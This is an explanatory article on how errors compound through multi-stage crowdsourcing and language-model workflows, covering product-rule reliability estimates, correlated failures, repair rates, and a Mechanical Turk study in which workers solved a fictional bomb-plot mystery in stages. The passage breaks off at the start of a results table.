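# Compounding errors in multi-stage crowd work and the cost of making each step reliable

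## What a multi-stage crowd workflow is

In a multi-stage crowd workflow, many people complete a large task in small pieces, and some of them work on what others have produced. The workers are usually strangers who work online for small payments. One person may mark the mistakes in a paragraph, another may correct one of them, and a third may judge whether the correction is good. Researchers were building such workflows by 2009, and engineers now build very similar ones out of calls to language models. A recurring difficulty is that a person late in the workflow can do careful, correct work on something that was already wrong.

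### Microtasks and why requesters cut work up

The research workflows described here ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in late 2005. Employers, called *requesters*, posted tasks, and approved workers chose which ones to do. At one time, more than 500,000 workers had signed up. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training among the tasks. She relied on the site as a full-time job and calls the work typically underpaid.

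Mechanical Turk paid workers a few cents per task, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*. *TurKit*, a paper by Little, Chilton and colleagues about a programming toolkit for the site, reports that about a year of their own experiments cost $364.85 for 29,731 completed assignments, or a little over one cent each. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for the service, but other companies still recruit people online for this kind of work.

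These conditions are most of the reason requesters split work into small tasks. Someone who has a minute to spare and expects a few cents will not write an encyclopedia article, and the requester knows almost nothing about that person's skill or patience. Amazon recommended crowdsourcing as a way to break a slow manual project into smaller tasks, or "microtasks". Small tasks also let many people work at once and limit the damage one careless worker can do directly, though not necessarily the indirect damage.

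Many projects can be split into independent tasks. Labeling a thousand photographs, for example, is a thousand separate tasks, and a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the others. A translation, a summary or a travel plan is harder to split. In *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing*, Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024) survey tasks that have many acceptable answers and observe that they usually consist of subtasks that depend on one another. Someone therefore has to design a workflow, which sets the order of the subtasks, who sees whose output, and how the results are combined.

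### Four common shapes

The simplest multi-stage workflow is a chain, in which each worker receives the previous worker's output, works on it and passes the result on. Little and colleagues describe a nearly pure chain that Manal Dia ran on Mechanical Turk for a master's thesis. Each person in a row received a random number between −10 and 10 and had to guess whether the sum of all the numbers in the row was positive or negative. They saw their own number, their place in the row and the previous person's guess. In a row of ten, the last person therefore learned about the other nine numbers only from the ninth person's guess, which was a single word, "positive" or "negative" (some runs also allowed "I don't know").

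A split-and-merge workflow divides a task, gives the parts to different people and then joins the results. The transcription company CastingWords, for example, cut long recordings into overlapping segments, had workers transcribe them, checked the transcripts and joined them. CrowdForge, a research system, generalized this approach into three kinds of task. Boris Smus, who programmed it, describes a *partition* task as turning one problem into many, a *map* task as doing one small unit of work, and a *reduce* task as combining many results into one.

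An article about a city shows how the three fit together. One worker writes an outline with headings such as "History", "Geography" and "Getting around". For each heading, several workers each submit one fact. Another worker turns the facts for one heading into a paragraph, and a program then puts the paragraphs one after another. Finding facts and writing prose are separate tasks because together they would be too much for one microtask. The number of fact-finding tasks depends on the outline, so the requester does not know it beforehand. If the outline leaves out a heading such as "Neighbourhoods", no worker looks for facts on that topic.

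In repeated improvement, by contrast, workers take turns revising the whole text. In the basic TurKit program, one worker writes or improves a description, other workers vote on whether the new version is better than the old one, and the program keeps the winner. This repeats a fixed number of times. In one run, the workers described a photograph of lightning over rooftops. The first wrote a single short sentence. The next two reworked it, and voters accepted both changes. The fourth replaced the detail about clouds and buildings with praise for the photographer. Only one voter in five preferred that version, so the program discarded it and the fifth worker started from the third version. Each worker sees the best text so far, which helps if the text is good but constrains them if it is not. Little and colleagues noticed that people tended to keep the style and formatting that earlier workers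 had introduced.

Turkomatic, another research system, lets the crowd decide how to divide the work. The requester supplies only the overall request. Workers break it into subtasks, which the system posts for other workers to complete or break down further. CrowdForge also lets a worker write the outline, but the requester decides in advance that workers will collect facts after the outline is written and then write paragraphs from those facts. In Turkomatic, workers decide the order of the steps too. This spares the requester a good deal of design work, but it leaves what may be the most consequential decision in the workflow to someone the requester has never met.

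Real workflows mix these shapes. For example, a split-and-merge workflow may include a small improvement loop for each paragraph, or a vote among several outlines before any fact-finding starts.

### One paragraph through its stages

Suppose a requester wants to correct this notice: "The museum open at nine. Visitors should buy there tickets online. The café closes early on Monday's." Each sentence contains one mistake.

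In the first stage, a worker reads the notice and marks whatever looks wrong. This worker marks "open" and "there" but misses the apostrophe in "Monday's". The program that runs the workflow then creates a correction task for each mark. One worker sees the opening sentence with "open" highlighted and writes "opens". Another sees the middle sentence with "there" highlighted and writes "their". Each correction then goes to a checker, who compares the new sentence with the old one and approves the change. Finally, the program puts the approved sentences back into the notice and returns it to the requester.

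The notice still has a mistake in its third sentence. Nobody after the first worker had any reason to look there, because the marks were the only instructions passed on to the later tasks. The correctors and checkers did their work properly, and paying them more would have changed nothing. (Find-Fix-Verify, the best-known workflow of this type, therefore has several people look for mistakes.) The first worker could also have marked "nine", which is correct. The requester would then have paid for an unnecessary correction and check, and the corrector might have trusted the mark and made the sentence worse.

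A *step* is one small unit of work, done by one worker or model, whose output is used later. Writing "their" was a step. A *stage* is all the steps of one kind in a workflow, so the two corrections form the correction stage.

The *step error rate* is the probability that a step's output is wrong when its input was right. Without the condition on the input, a corrector would be blamed for mistakes that nobody had marked. A 2009 workshop paper by Little and colleagues gives a real example. They wrote feedback on a student's paper in deliberately bad handwriting and offered workers five cents to make progress on deciphering it. Each worker started from an earlier worker's version and put doubtful words in parentheses. The first version described the student's style as a bit too "(phoney)". A few versions later, the parentheses were gone but "phoney" remained, though the handwritten word was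 "flowery". The worker who removed the parentheses made a new error by presenting a guess as certain, while any worker who then copied the sentence only passed that error on.

*End-to-end reliability* is the probability that the workflow's final output is right. This is what the requester cares about most, and it can be low even when every step has a small error rate. It also depends on what counts as right. For the museum notice, the standard could be that no mistakes remain and none have been added. No such test exists for an encyclopedia article. Chai and colleagues define quality as conformance to requirements, so the requester must state the requirements before anyone can measure a failure rate.

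A requester can test how well one stage works by giving it *gold-standard input*, which is input known to be correct. For the correction stage, that would be sentences in which a careful editor has marked every real mistake and nothing else. Any errors in the output then come from the correction stage itself. With ordinary input, the output would mix the correctors' errors with those of the people who did the marking, and the two are hard to tell apart.

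Two remedies are common. *Redundancy* means giving the same step to several workers and combining their answers. If three people had read the notice for mistakes, one of them might have caught the apostrophe. Combining answers is easy when workers mark words or choose from a list, because identical answers can be counted. It is much harder when workers write sentences, because two people seldom write the same one even if both do well. *Verification* avoids that problem by having other workers judge an output instead of producing it again, as the checkers did above. TurKit can prevent workers from voting on text they wrote themselves.

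However, a verification step can be wrong like any other step. In the lightning run, four of the five voters approved a longer final version that brought back the misspelling "lightening", which an earlier worker had removed. The voters were asked which description was better overall, not whether the spelling was correct, and the longer one may well have been better.

### Models in place of workers

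Language models now do many of the steps that requesters once gave to crowd workers. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) break a task into steps, run a model separately on each one, and feed the output of one or more steps into the next. They say crowdsourcing inspired the idea. Their main example turns blunt feedback on a presentation into something friendlier and more useful. One step extracts the separate problems, such as too many words on the slides, another suggests improvements for each problem, and the last combines them into a kind paragraph. The same model does every step, with different instructions for each. If the first step misses a problem, the final paragraph will not mention it.

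Crowd workflows split up tasks mostly because people have limited time and attention, whereas Wu and colleagues did so because the models of 2022 were weak at multi-step reasoning and sensitive to how a user phrased a request. It has also become harder to separate human work from model work. Mint cites a 2023 Swiss study which found that up to 46 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk did their tasks with the help of AI models. That is an upper figure from a single study and is weak evidence about other tasks, but a requester who pays three people for independent answers may be getting the same model's answer from all of them.

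*Amplification* applies the same kind of decomposition to training and supervising AI systems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, is about tasks too complicated for a person to perform or judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. A person can still split such a task into smaller questions, such as which attacks on the servers are possible, which attacks on the routers are possible, and how the two might interact. Each of these splits again, forming a tree with questions at the bottom that a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. An AI system first learns to answer the smallest questions from human demonstrations. A person then splits a slightly larger question, the system answers the parts, and the person combines the answers. The system trains on the combined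 answer to learn to answer the larger question directly, and the process repeats with still larger questions. Most of the sub-answers need to be right because the person combining them, who by assumption cannot judge the answer to the whole task directly, has little else to go on. A wrong combined answer can also affect the answers to larger questions, because the system trains on it and then uses what it has learned to answer their parts. Christiano's proposed remedy for occasional failures, *reliability amplification*, combines several copies of an agent that usually works into one that fails less often.

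## Estimating the error of a whole workflow from its steps

A requester who knows how often each step goes wrong can estimate how often the whole workflow will, usually by multiplying the steps' success rates. This estimate can be far off because it assumes that every step matters, that nobody repairs a mistake, and that an answer is either right or wrong.

### A chain in which every step must be right

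Botanists identify plants with a key, which is a series of yes/no questions such as "Do the leaves grow in pairs?" Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer gives the species. Suppose twenty workers identify the plant in a photograph, each answering one question. If one answers wrongly, the later workers get questions meant for a different group of plants. The species is right only if all twenty answers are right.

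Let ε be the error rate of each step. The first worker is right with probability 1 − ε. If so, the second is also right with probability 1 − ε, so both are right with probability (1 − ε)². For n steps, the probability that every worker is right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If workers are right 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, they name the right plant with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

This derivation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each factor is the chance that a step is right when every earlier step was right, and the chain rule of probability lets us multiply such chances. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to analyze models that keep checked intermediate results. Dependence matters when the requester has measured the steps in some other way, as many do.

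Requesters often start with an acceptable total error δ and work back to the error rate each step can have. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to 1 − δ gives a step error rate of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n). For 20 steps and a total error of 5%, that is about 0.26%. Liu and colleagues also use a simpler rule that allows each step an error rate of δ/n, which here is 0.05/20, or 0.25%.

The simpler rule is slightly stricter than necessary, but it is safe however the steps depend on one another, because the chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing. Reducing errors from 10% to 0.26% is an almost fortyfold cut, which is expensive if it has to come from repeated answers.

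The same formula shows how long a chain can be before it fails more often than not. The chance of success drops below one half at the seventh step if each step is 90% accurate, at the 69th if each is 99% accurate, and at the 693rd if each is 99.9% accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that once steps are accurate, a small further improvement makes much longer chains possible.

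### A tree of sub-questions

In amplification, the steps form a tree. If each question splits into three sub-questions, and the splitting is repeated for four levels, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. If each answer is right 99% of the time, given right answers below it, all 121 are right with probability 0.99¹²¹, or 30%. On average, about 1.2 answers are wrong. A 95% chance of having none wrong would require an error rate of about 0.04% per question.

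Another level adds 243 questions, and the 30% drops to under 3%. The number of moves in a puzzle can grow as quickly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) compares several puzzles at an assumed error rate of 5% per move. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, five disks take 31 moves and six take 63. At that error rate, the chance of a perfect solution is 20% with five disks and 4% with six.

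If every answer in the tree has to be right, being only five answers deep doesn't reduce the chance of error. The product rule uses only the number of required stages, which *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting separately from the length of the longest dependent sequence.

### Wrong sub-answers that change nothing

The 30% is the chance that every answer in the tree is right. The chance that the top answer is right can be much higher, depending on how the answers combine.

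Suppose three workers each check a different server for a security update, and each is right 90% of the time. Their answers are combined to determine whether all three servers have the update. If all three do, the combined answer is right only when every worker is right, which happens 73% of the time. If none do, the combined answer is wrong only when every worker is wrong, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

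The figures swap when the question is whether any of the three servers has been attacked. If all three have been attacked, one correct report is enough, and the combined answer is right 99.9% of the time. If none has, a single false alarm makes the combined answer wrong, so it is right only 73% of the time. If exactly one has, the combined answer is a correct "yes" 92% of the time, although occasionally only because a false alarm about another server made up for the missed attack.

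A majority rule falls in between. Suppose the question is whether most of the three servers have the update. If all three have it, the answer is right 97% of the time. If only two have it, the answer is right 83% of the time, because a mistake about either of them can change the result. So how much error a workflow tolerates depends partly on the true answers, which the requester doesn't know beforehand.

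The differences become very large over a whole tree. Suppose all 121 questions are yes/no, the correct answer to each is "yes", and each worker makes an error 1% of the time. If the answer to every question above the bottom level is "yes" only when all three of its parts are "yes", the top answer is right 31% of the time. This is slightly higher than the 30% chance that no worker makes an error, because two wrong answers can cancel out. If the answer to each of those questions is instead the majority answer of its parts, the top answer is right 99% of the time.

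### Later steps that repair errors

The product rule also assumes that errors are never corrected. This is nearly true in a plant key, but in other workflows a later worker may notice and correct a mistake, as crowd workers sometimes do with each other's text.

Suppose a step makes correct work incorrect with probability ε and corrects incorrect work with probability r, the repair rate. If the work is correct with probability p before a step, it is correct with probability p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)r afterward. This probability stops changing when errors are introduced as often as they are repaired, at pε = (1 − p)r, so over a long chain it approaches r/(r + ε).

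With a 10% error rate and a 30% repair rate at each step, the chance that the final version is right levels off at 75%. It does so well before twenty steps, and continuing to a hundred would not lower it further. The chance that none of the twenty steps introduced an error is only 12%, but the requester may not care about that if the final version is right.

Repair also makes the target easier to reach. If workers fix half of the errors they receive, a long chain is 95% reliable with a step error rate of 2.6%, ten times the 0.26% that a chain without repair requires. However, repair can't fully replace accuracy. At a 10% step error rate, the chain is only about 91% reliable even if workers fix every error they receive, because no one fixes the last worker's own errors.

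For yes/no answers, some repairs are second mistakes that reverse the first. If each worker passes on the previous answer but accidentally reverses it 10% of the time, r equals ε and the chain's accuracy settles at 50%, the same as guessing.

Some errors also become impossible to undo, for instance once somebody has sent a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a state of permanent failure to the model. In its example, each step has a 3% chance of contaminating clean work and a 5% chance of turning contaminated work into permanent failure. Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps, and about 5% of runs are still clean. With a repair rate of 25%, both figures are about 60%. But even with repair, just under half a percent of the surviving runs fail permanently at each step, so only about 10% are left by step 500.

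These rates are invented, and measured repair rates are harder to find. Several results cited by Wang and colleagues suggest that a worker who is right 90% of the time will fix fewer than 90% of the errors that arrive. In SWE-agent, a system in which a model edits code, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may come from difficult files, which would cause both the first failure and the later ones. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which putting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy, which is better evidence that errors themselves cause further errors.

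### Graded quality

The chance that every answer is correct is the wrong measure for some work. If twenty workers each label a different photograph and are right 90% of the time, the requester gets 18 correct labels on average. If their errors are independent, the set has no errors 12% of the time, at most one 39% of the time, and at most two 68% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the labels are for.

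When workers revise the same text in turn, losses can still accumulate. If each rewriting keeps 99% of the information it receives, about 82% survives twenty rewritings. The loss is gradual, and the requester can decide how much is tolerable. But it is hard to measure, because two texts that each keep 82% of the information may have lost very different things. For example, a stray apostrophe in a notice makes it less useful, but not as much as the wrong opening hours would.

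### Steps that fail together

The requester in the plant key example could measure each of the twenty questions separately, always giving workers the right previous answers. If each question has an average error rate of 10% over many photographs, the product rule again gives a 12% chance that all twenty answers are right, but this time the estimate may be badly wrong.

If half of the photographs are sharp and workers never make mistakes on them, while the other half are blurred and workers are wrong 20% of the time, the average error rate is still 10%. But every sharp photograph and about 1% of the blurred ones get the right name, so the chain succeeds just over 50% of the time. The errors are concentrated in the blurred photographs, and further errors on a photograph that has already failed don't lower the success rate.

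The chance that two steps both succeed equals the product of their success rates plus the covariance of their successes, which measures how much they tend to succeed together. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time, instead of the 81% expected if they were independent. For longer chains, positive correlation between pairs of steps doesn't guarantee a success rate above the product of the steps' rates, but a shared difficulty that makes all the steps easier or harder together does.

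Dependence between errors can also make the chain fail more often. Suppose a team of twenty always includes two people who answer wrongly, and the program randomly assigns each person one of the twenty questions about a plant. Each question still has a 10% error rate, but every plant gets exactly two wrong answers, so the chain never succeeds. Twenty steps with a 10% error rate can therefore succeed anywhere between 0% and 90% of the time, and the 12% figure holds only if failures are independent.

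The safest way to avoid this problem is to measure each step only on jobs in which all the earlier steps actually succeeded. In the photograph example, the later questions would mostly be about sharp pictures, the measured error rates would fall, and the product of the success rates would be the correct 50%. If that is impractical, the requester can multiply the success rates within each kind of job and then average the products. Peng and colleagues warn that multiplying averages over all the tasks can give a different number.

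*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles* mistakenly treats the product rule as an upper limit, arguing that an error that makes the next step harder can only reduce success. But by the product rule's standard, a chain has failed once it contains an error, so later errors can reduce only the chance of a repair, not the chance of a perfect run.

A large test of AI agents found success well above the product. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models jobs that involve calls to simulated online services, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. They multiplied each model's success rates on the single subtasks of a given simulated world to predict its success on the chain. For two subtasks the prediction was almost exact, at 84.4% against an observed 84.3%. For 20 subtasks it was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. (These figures leave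 out chains in two families that contained many cases no model could pass.)

Wan and colleagues suggest that a model that copes with the early part of a world tends to cope with the rest. Their counts imply that failures were concentrated in two of the nine worlds, where the models completed only about 11% of the 20-subtask chains, compared with about 92% in the other seven. But this clustering doesn't explain the whole gap. The graders checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later subtasks depended on, and a typical successful run made 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks. Some of the steps in the product were therefore unnecessary, and the study doesn't separate the effect of these steps from that of clustering.

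*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right. The product of the steps' success rates is worth comparing with the result of a trial run but is a poor substitute for one.

### Does reliability fall faster than the product rule predicts?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report that it does. They tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by the time a person would need into short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long (120 or more), with 33 tasks from each field in each group. The models tried each task three times under each of two control programs and completed 23,392 attempts in total.

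With the simpler control program, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. Scores that gave partial credit also fell, from 0.81 to 0.59 out of 1. To test whether the error rate was constant, Khanal and colleagues treated a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. They highlight two models that did worse than a constant rate predicts. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 28.6% on medium ones, but its actual rate was 12.1%. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on long ones, but its actual rate was 22.2%.

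They attribute the shortfall to positive correlation between errors, arguing that an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to persist in it rather than recover. This may well be true, but it can't cause the shortfall, because the constant-rate prediction already assumes that agents never recover, and clustered errors raise the chance of a run with no errors.

They correctly show in their appendix that correlation increases the variance in the number of failed steps, but they wrongly conclude that this makes a run without failures less likely. With the average number of failures fixed, a larger variance usually means more runs with many failures and more runs with none. For example, if twenty steps all fail together in 10% of runs, the true success rate is 90%, but the inequality in the appendix puts it below one in a hundred million.

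A higher error rate in longer tasks explains both cases. Mistral Nemo's result on medium tasks fits a rise from about 47% to 65% in its error rate per short task's worth of work, and Qwen3 30B's result on long tasks fits a rise from 24% to 31%. Khanal and colleagues also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of a task in 1% of attempts at short tasks but 25% of attempts at very long ones. This probably means the longer tasks were harder from the start. Khanal and colleagues interpret it as a sign of correlated errors, but the first part has no earlier part from which to inherit an error.

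Even so, the two highlighted cases are not typical. This is the same prediction for all ten models on long tasks, with the success rates that Khanal and colleagues report:

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
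| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. GLM-4.5 Air's shortfall is well within the margin of error. Qwen3 30B's may be too, because its success rate on short tasks is uncertain by 8.6 points either way, so its predicted rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 51%.

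The factor of four is also questionable. It roughly matches the study's software examples, where a short task takes 4 to 6 actions and a long one 15 to 25. But every long task takes a person at least six times as long as any short one, and with a factor of six, all ten models beat the prediction. On the medium tasks, however, six of the ten fall short of the prediction based on Khanal and colleagues' factor of two.

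So the study doesn't establish that success generally declines faster than the product rule predicts, or that the error rate keeps rising with length. Success barely changed between long and very long tasks. The long tasks also weren't made by joining short ones together. A short task might be to correct a single mistake in a program, and a long one to add a login system to four parts of a web application. The partial-credit score fell much more in some fields than in others, from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where tasks that take a person most of an hour may need only a handful of actions.

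Peng and colleagues distinguish between longer tasks containing harder work and work becoming harder because of what has already happened. To tell these apart, a tester has to give the same agent the same step with different histories. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in one program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. The bugs were the same in both cases, so harder bugs can't explain the drop. But the drop doesn't show that the step error rate rises, since some of the agents' earlier changes were wrong and later fixes had to build on them.

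Success rates over tasks of different lengths can't by themselves show whether the chance of failure is constant within each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time roughly fits data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord also noted that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly with length than any constant failure rate would predict, even if the rate is constant within each task. Easy tasks have the same effect here as sharp pictures in the photograph example.

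Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve that seems to show a falling error rate may come from tasks in which the rate is falling, constant or rising, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. If the error rate is constant within a task, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises as the agent proceeds, it is less likely to succeed at the two-hour task.

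This test showed no clear case of a falling error rate in METR's data. In the first release, the results for the five strongest models pointed to a rising rate. In the second, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The first result could also arise because human time is a loose measure of a task's difficulty for an AI agent. Zhao concludes that deciding between these explanations requires experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

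## Finding where errors enter and how they travel

A requester can't tell from a workflow's overall success rate which stage to fix, because a wrong final answer may come from a mistake in the last stage or from errors in the input it received. To find out, the requester can run each stage on both correct input and the crowd's output from earlier stages, the same kind of comparison as in the ChainSWE test.

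### Running each stage twice

The comparison requires a job whose answer somebody already knows.

1. Someone who knows the answer writes down the correct output of every stage. The correct output of one stage is the gold-standard input of the next.
2. Workers run the whole workflow in the usual way, and the program saves what each stage produces.
3. Other workers run each stage again on gold-standard input, with the same instructions and pay. The first stage needs only one run because no earlier worker has touched its input.
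4. The requester compares both outputs of each stage with the correct one and traces every difference back to its origin.

An error is *new* if workers made it themselves, as with every error in the gold-standard run, and *inherited* if it was already in their input. An inherited error becomes a *compounding* error if workers make it worse, for instance by inventing a connection between an irrelevant fact and a relevant one. Workers also sometimes *repair* an error, even if that was not part of their task.

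Suppose workers correct 100 sentences like those in the museum notice, each with one mistake. When crowd workers mark the mistakes first, 30 remain after correction. If only 5 remain when an editor marks them all instead, the requester should improve the marking. If 25 remain, better marking would remove only about 5 of the 30. The subtraction is approximate because compounding errors and repairs both affect the number left after crowd marking.

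### A fictional bomb plot in five stages

In *Dropping the Baton* (2019), Li, Manns and colleagues made this comparison with 325 Mechanical Turk workers. They adapted a mystery from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. The workers knew the names of four terrorists and the date and time of their planned bombing, and had to find the target from 15 reports. Ten reports contained useful evidence, and the other five described similar but unrelated activities to mislead the workers. The target was the New York Stock Exchange, where one of the terrorists had access to the vending machines under a false name.

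The workflow had five stages:

- **Filtering:** Three workers rated each report's relevance, and the program kept the reports that a majority considered relevant.
- **Extraction:** One worker wrote down the important facts in each report as short sentences, and another reviewed them.
- **Tagging:** Three workers tagged each fact with any possible target it mentioned. The program then collected the facts about each place into a profile.
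- **Ranking:** Three workers rated how likely each place was to be the target.
- **Writing:** One worker turned the winning profile into a story that explained the plot, and another reviewed it.

In the main comparison, each worker in the first four stages saw a single report, fact or profile.

At the filtering stage, workers kept 7 of the 10 relevant reports and 2 of the 5 misleading ones. Two of the lost reports mentioned terrorists only by their aliases, and a worker who saw only one report could not know whose aliases they were. Workers also rejected a report that named a terrorist outright, and two of its three raters didn't mention the name in their explanations. One of the lost reports was the only one about the Stock Exchange, so no later worker could choose the right answer, however careful they were.

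The next workers extracted 16 facts from the nine remaining reports. Everything in the three lost reports was missing, and the two misleading reports added irrelevant facts. The workers also made many new errors. One wrote that Cedric Whappadder, one of the terrorists, would pick up a carpet. Whappadder actually owned the carpet shop, and the "carpet" was explosives that somebody else would collect.

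These facts led to eight profiles, three of them based on irrelevant reports. Some of the extracted sentences were so badly written that the taggers found no evidence in useful facts. More taggers gave meaningless explanations for their choices than in the gold-standard run. But the taggers found nothing connecting three of the irrelevant facts to the plot, so those facts went no further.

At the ranking stage, an apartment in Queens, the address listed under two of the terrorists' aliases, ranked first, and "USA" came a close second. Workers did recognize irrelevant places as unlikely targets, but they couldn't rate the Stock Exchange because it had no profile.

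The final story contained one of the six key facts. The writers left out two irrelevant facts from the profile but repeated the mistake about the carpet, which had now passed through three later stages. Workers who received the gold-standard profile of the Stock Exchange wrote a story with all six facts. Li and colleagues then had four more pairs write from each profile. All four stories based on the gold-standard profile were complete, while three of the four based on the crowd's profile repeated the carpet mistake and the fourth was a single short phrase.

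### What the gold-standard runs could and couldn't establish

The contrast between six facts and one applies only to the writing stage. The writers with gold-standard input already had the answer and the evidence for it, so their success doesn't show that better filtering would have led the workflow to six facts. Li and colleagues found new errors in each of the first four stages even when the input was correct. They suggest that chaining the stages can succeed if each one improves. That may be true, but the extraction stage would have to improve a great deal, since it recovered only about half of the 19 gold-standard facts.

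In the extraction step, the group of workers given all ten relevant reports surprisingly extracted fewer of the right facts than the group given only seven relevant reports and two misleading ones. Better input is unlikely to have caused this, because each worker saw only one report, and seven of the reports were the same for both groups. The difference on those seven must come from the workers themselves.

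Li and colleagues suspected that people were doing the minimum, so they repeated the stage with 38 new workers and required at least two facts per report. Most wrote exactly two, and the quality didn't improve. The same design had worked in an earlier study with reports of 50 to 100 words, but most of these reports had about 400. A requester who had run this stage only once with each input might have concluded that misleading reports help people extract facts. Small differences between two such runs are weak evidence until both have been repeated several times. Li and colleagues did this fully only for the writing stage.

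Labeling the errors also takes some judgment. Li and colleagues count irrelevant facts extracted from misleading reports as compounding errors, but one could equally call them inherited, because the extractors only passed on what they received. It is easier to agree on whether a fact was lost at a stage than on why.

The time workers spent did not differ significantly between the two kinds of input at any stage. So there is no clear sign that workers gave up when their material was poor, although time is a crude measure of effort.

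The method is expensive because it requires extra workers. In the study, one ordinary run took 137 workers, and running the last four stages on gold-standard input took another 94. A requester would normally do this on a few pilot jobs before committing to a workflow, because the method requires correct outputs for each job tested, and a requester who already had those for every job wouldn't need the crowd.

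### Why omissions are harder to repair than wrong inclusions

The repairs that Li and colleagues call "accidental cures" were not entirely accidental, because workers in most stages judged again whether something had to do with the plot. If a misleading report got past the filter, workers could still discard its facts at the tagging stage or give a low rating to a profile built on it. A lost report could not be recovered this way, because none of the later tasks involved looking for it.

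If workers in a four-stage workflow kept 80% of the relevant items and 50% of the irrelevant ones at each stage, only 41% of the relevant items and 6% of the irrelevant ones would reach the end. The final collection would be clean but missing most of the relevant items, even though the workers did better than chance at every stage. In the earlier repair model, the repair rate may be high for wrong inclusions and close to zero for omissions, so a single average rate can be misleading.

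Workers can sometimes partly compensate for an omission. One reasoned that the target was probably near the carpet shop in North Bergen, New Jersey, where the explosives were. That was sensible, and the Stock Exchange is not far away, but the workers didn't have enough facts to identify that building.

Wrongly included items create more work in later stages and can mislead the people who receive them. If every profile took the same number of raters, 9 of the 24 people at the ranking stage were assessing profiles based on irrelevant reports. Even so, Li and colleagues recommend passing more items on, because they judge losing useful information to be worse than adding noise.

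In this case, the filter saved almost no workers and lost three of the ten useful reports. Filtering took 45 workers. Without it, the extraction stage would have needed 30 workers for 15 reports instead of 18 for nine. If the six additional reports had yielded facts at the same rate, they would have added about 11 facts, which would have required another 32 taggers. The later stages would therefore have needed 44 more workers, plus a few to rate any new profiles. (The number of workers is only a rough measure of cost, since some tasks take longer than others.) A filter would be much more worthwhile with thousands of reports, most of them irrelevant. Even then, a requester could keep any report that at least one of the three raters considers relevant, or have someone look again at reports on which the raters disagree.

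### Workers' trust in earlier work

Workers in the ordinary runs were told in the instructions that other workers had produced their input, but most still took it as correct. Li and colleagues contrast this with expert analysts, who usually go back to the raw material before relying on someone else's conclusions. The difference is partly due to the design, since the taggers received extracted facts instead of the reports. A tagger who doubted that Whappadder was collecting a carpet had nothing to check it against.

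But access to the source may not be enough. In *Teammate inaccuracy blindness* (2014), Kang, Kane and Kiesler gave people a complex detective task, with or without a progress report from a teammate. Participants who received accurate reports did better and those who received inaccurate ones did worse, yet participants rated their teammates as helpful even when they weren't. A follow-up, *Inaccuracy Blindness in Collaboration Persists, even with an Evaluation Prompt* (2018), tried to make participants more skeptical by prompting them to evaluate what they had received. The prompt partly worked in the first experiment, but participants in a larger one were still misled. Instructing workers to be skeptical is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

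Some workers in the bomb plot study did notice bad input and explained what was missing. Li and colleagues propose letting such workers send a task back to the previous stage, with a limit on the number of returns so that it doesn't circulate forever. This could help with an unreadable sentence, but it would help less with the carpet mistake, which was readable, and not at all with a report that the worker didn't know existed.

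### Showing workers one item, three items or all of them

Since some relevant reports made sense only alongside others, Li and colleagues also ran the workflow with three items per task, and again with all of a stage's items in one task. These are the results for the three ordinary runs:

| | One item | Three items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
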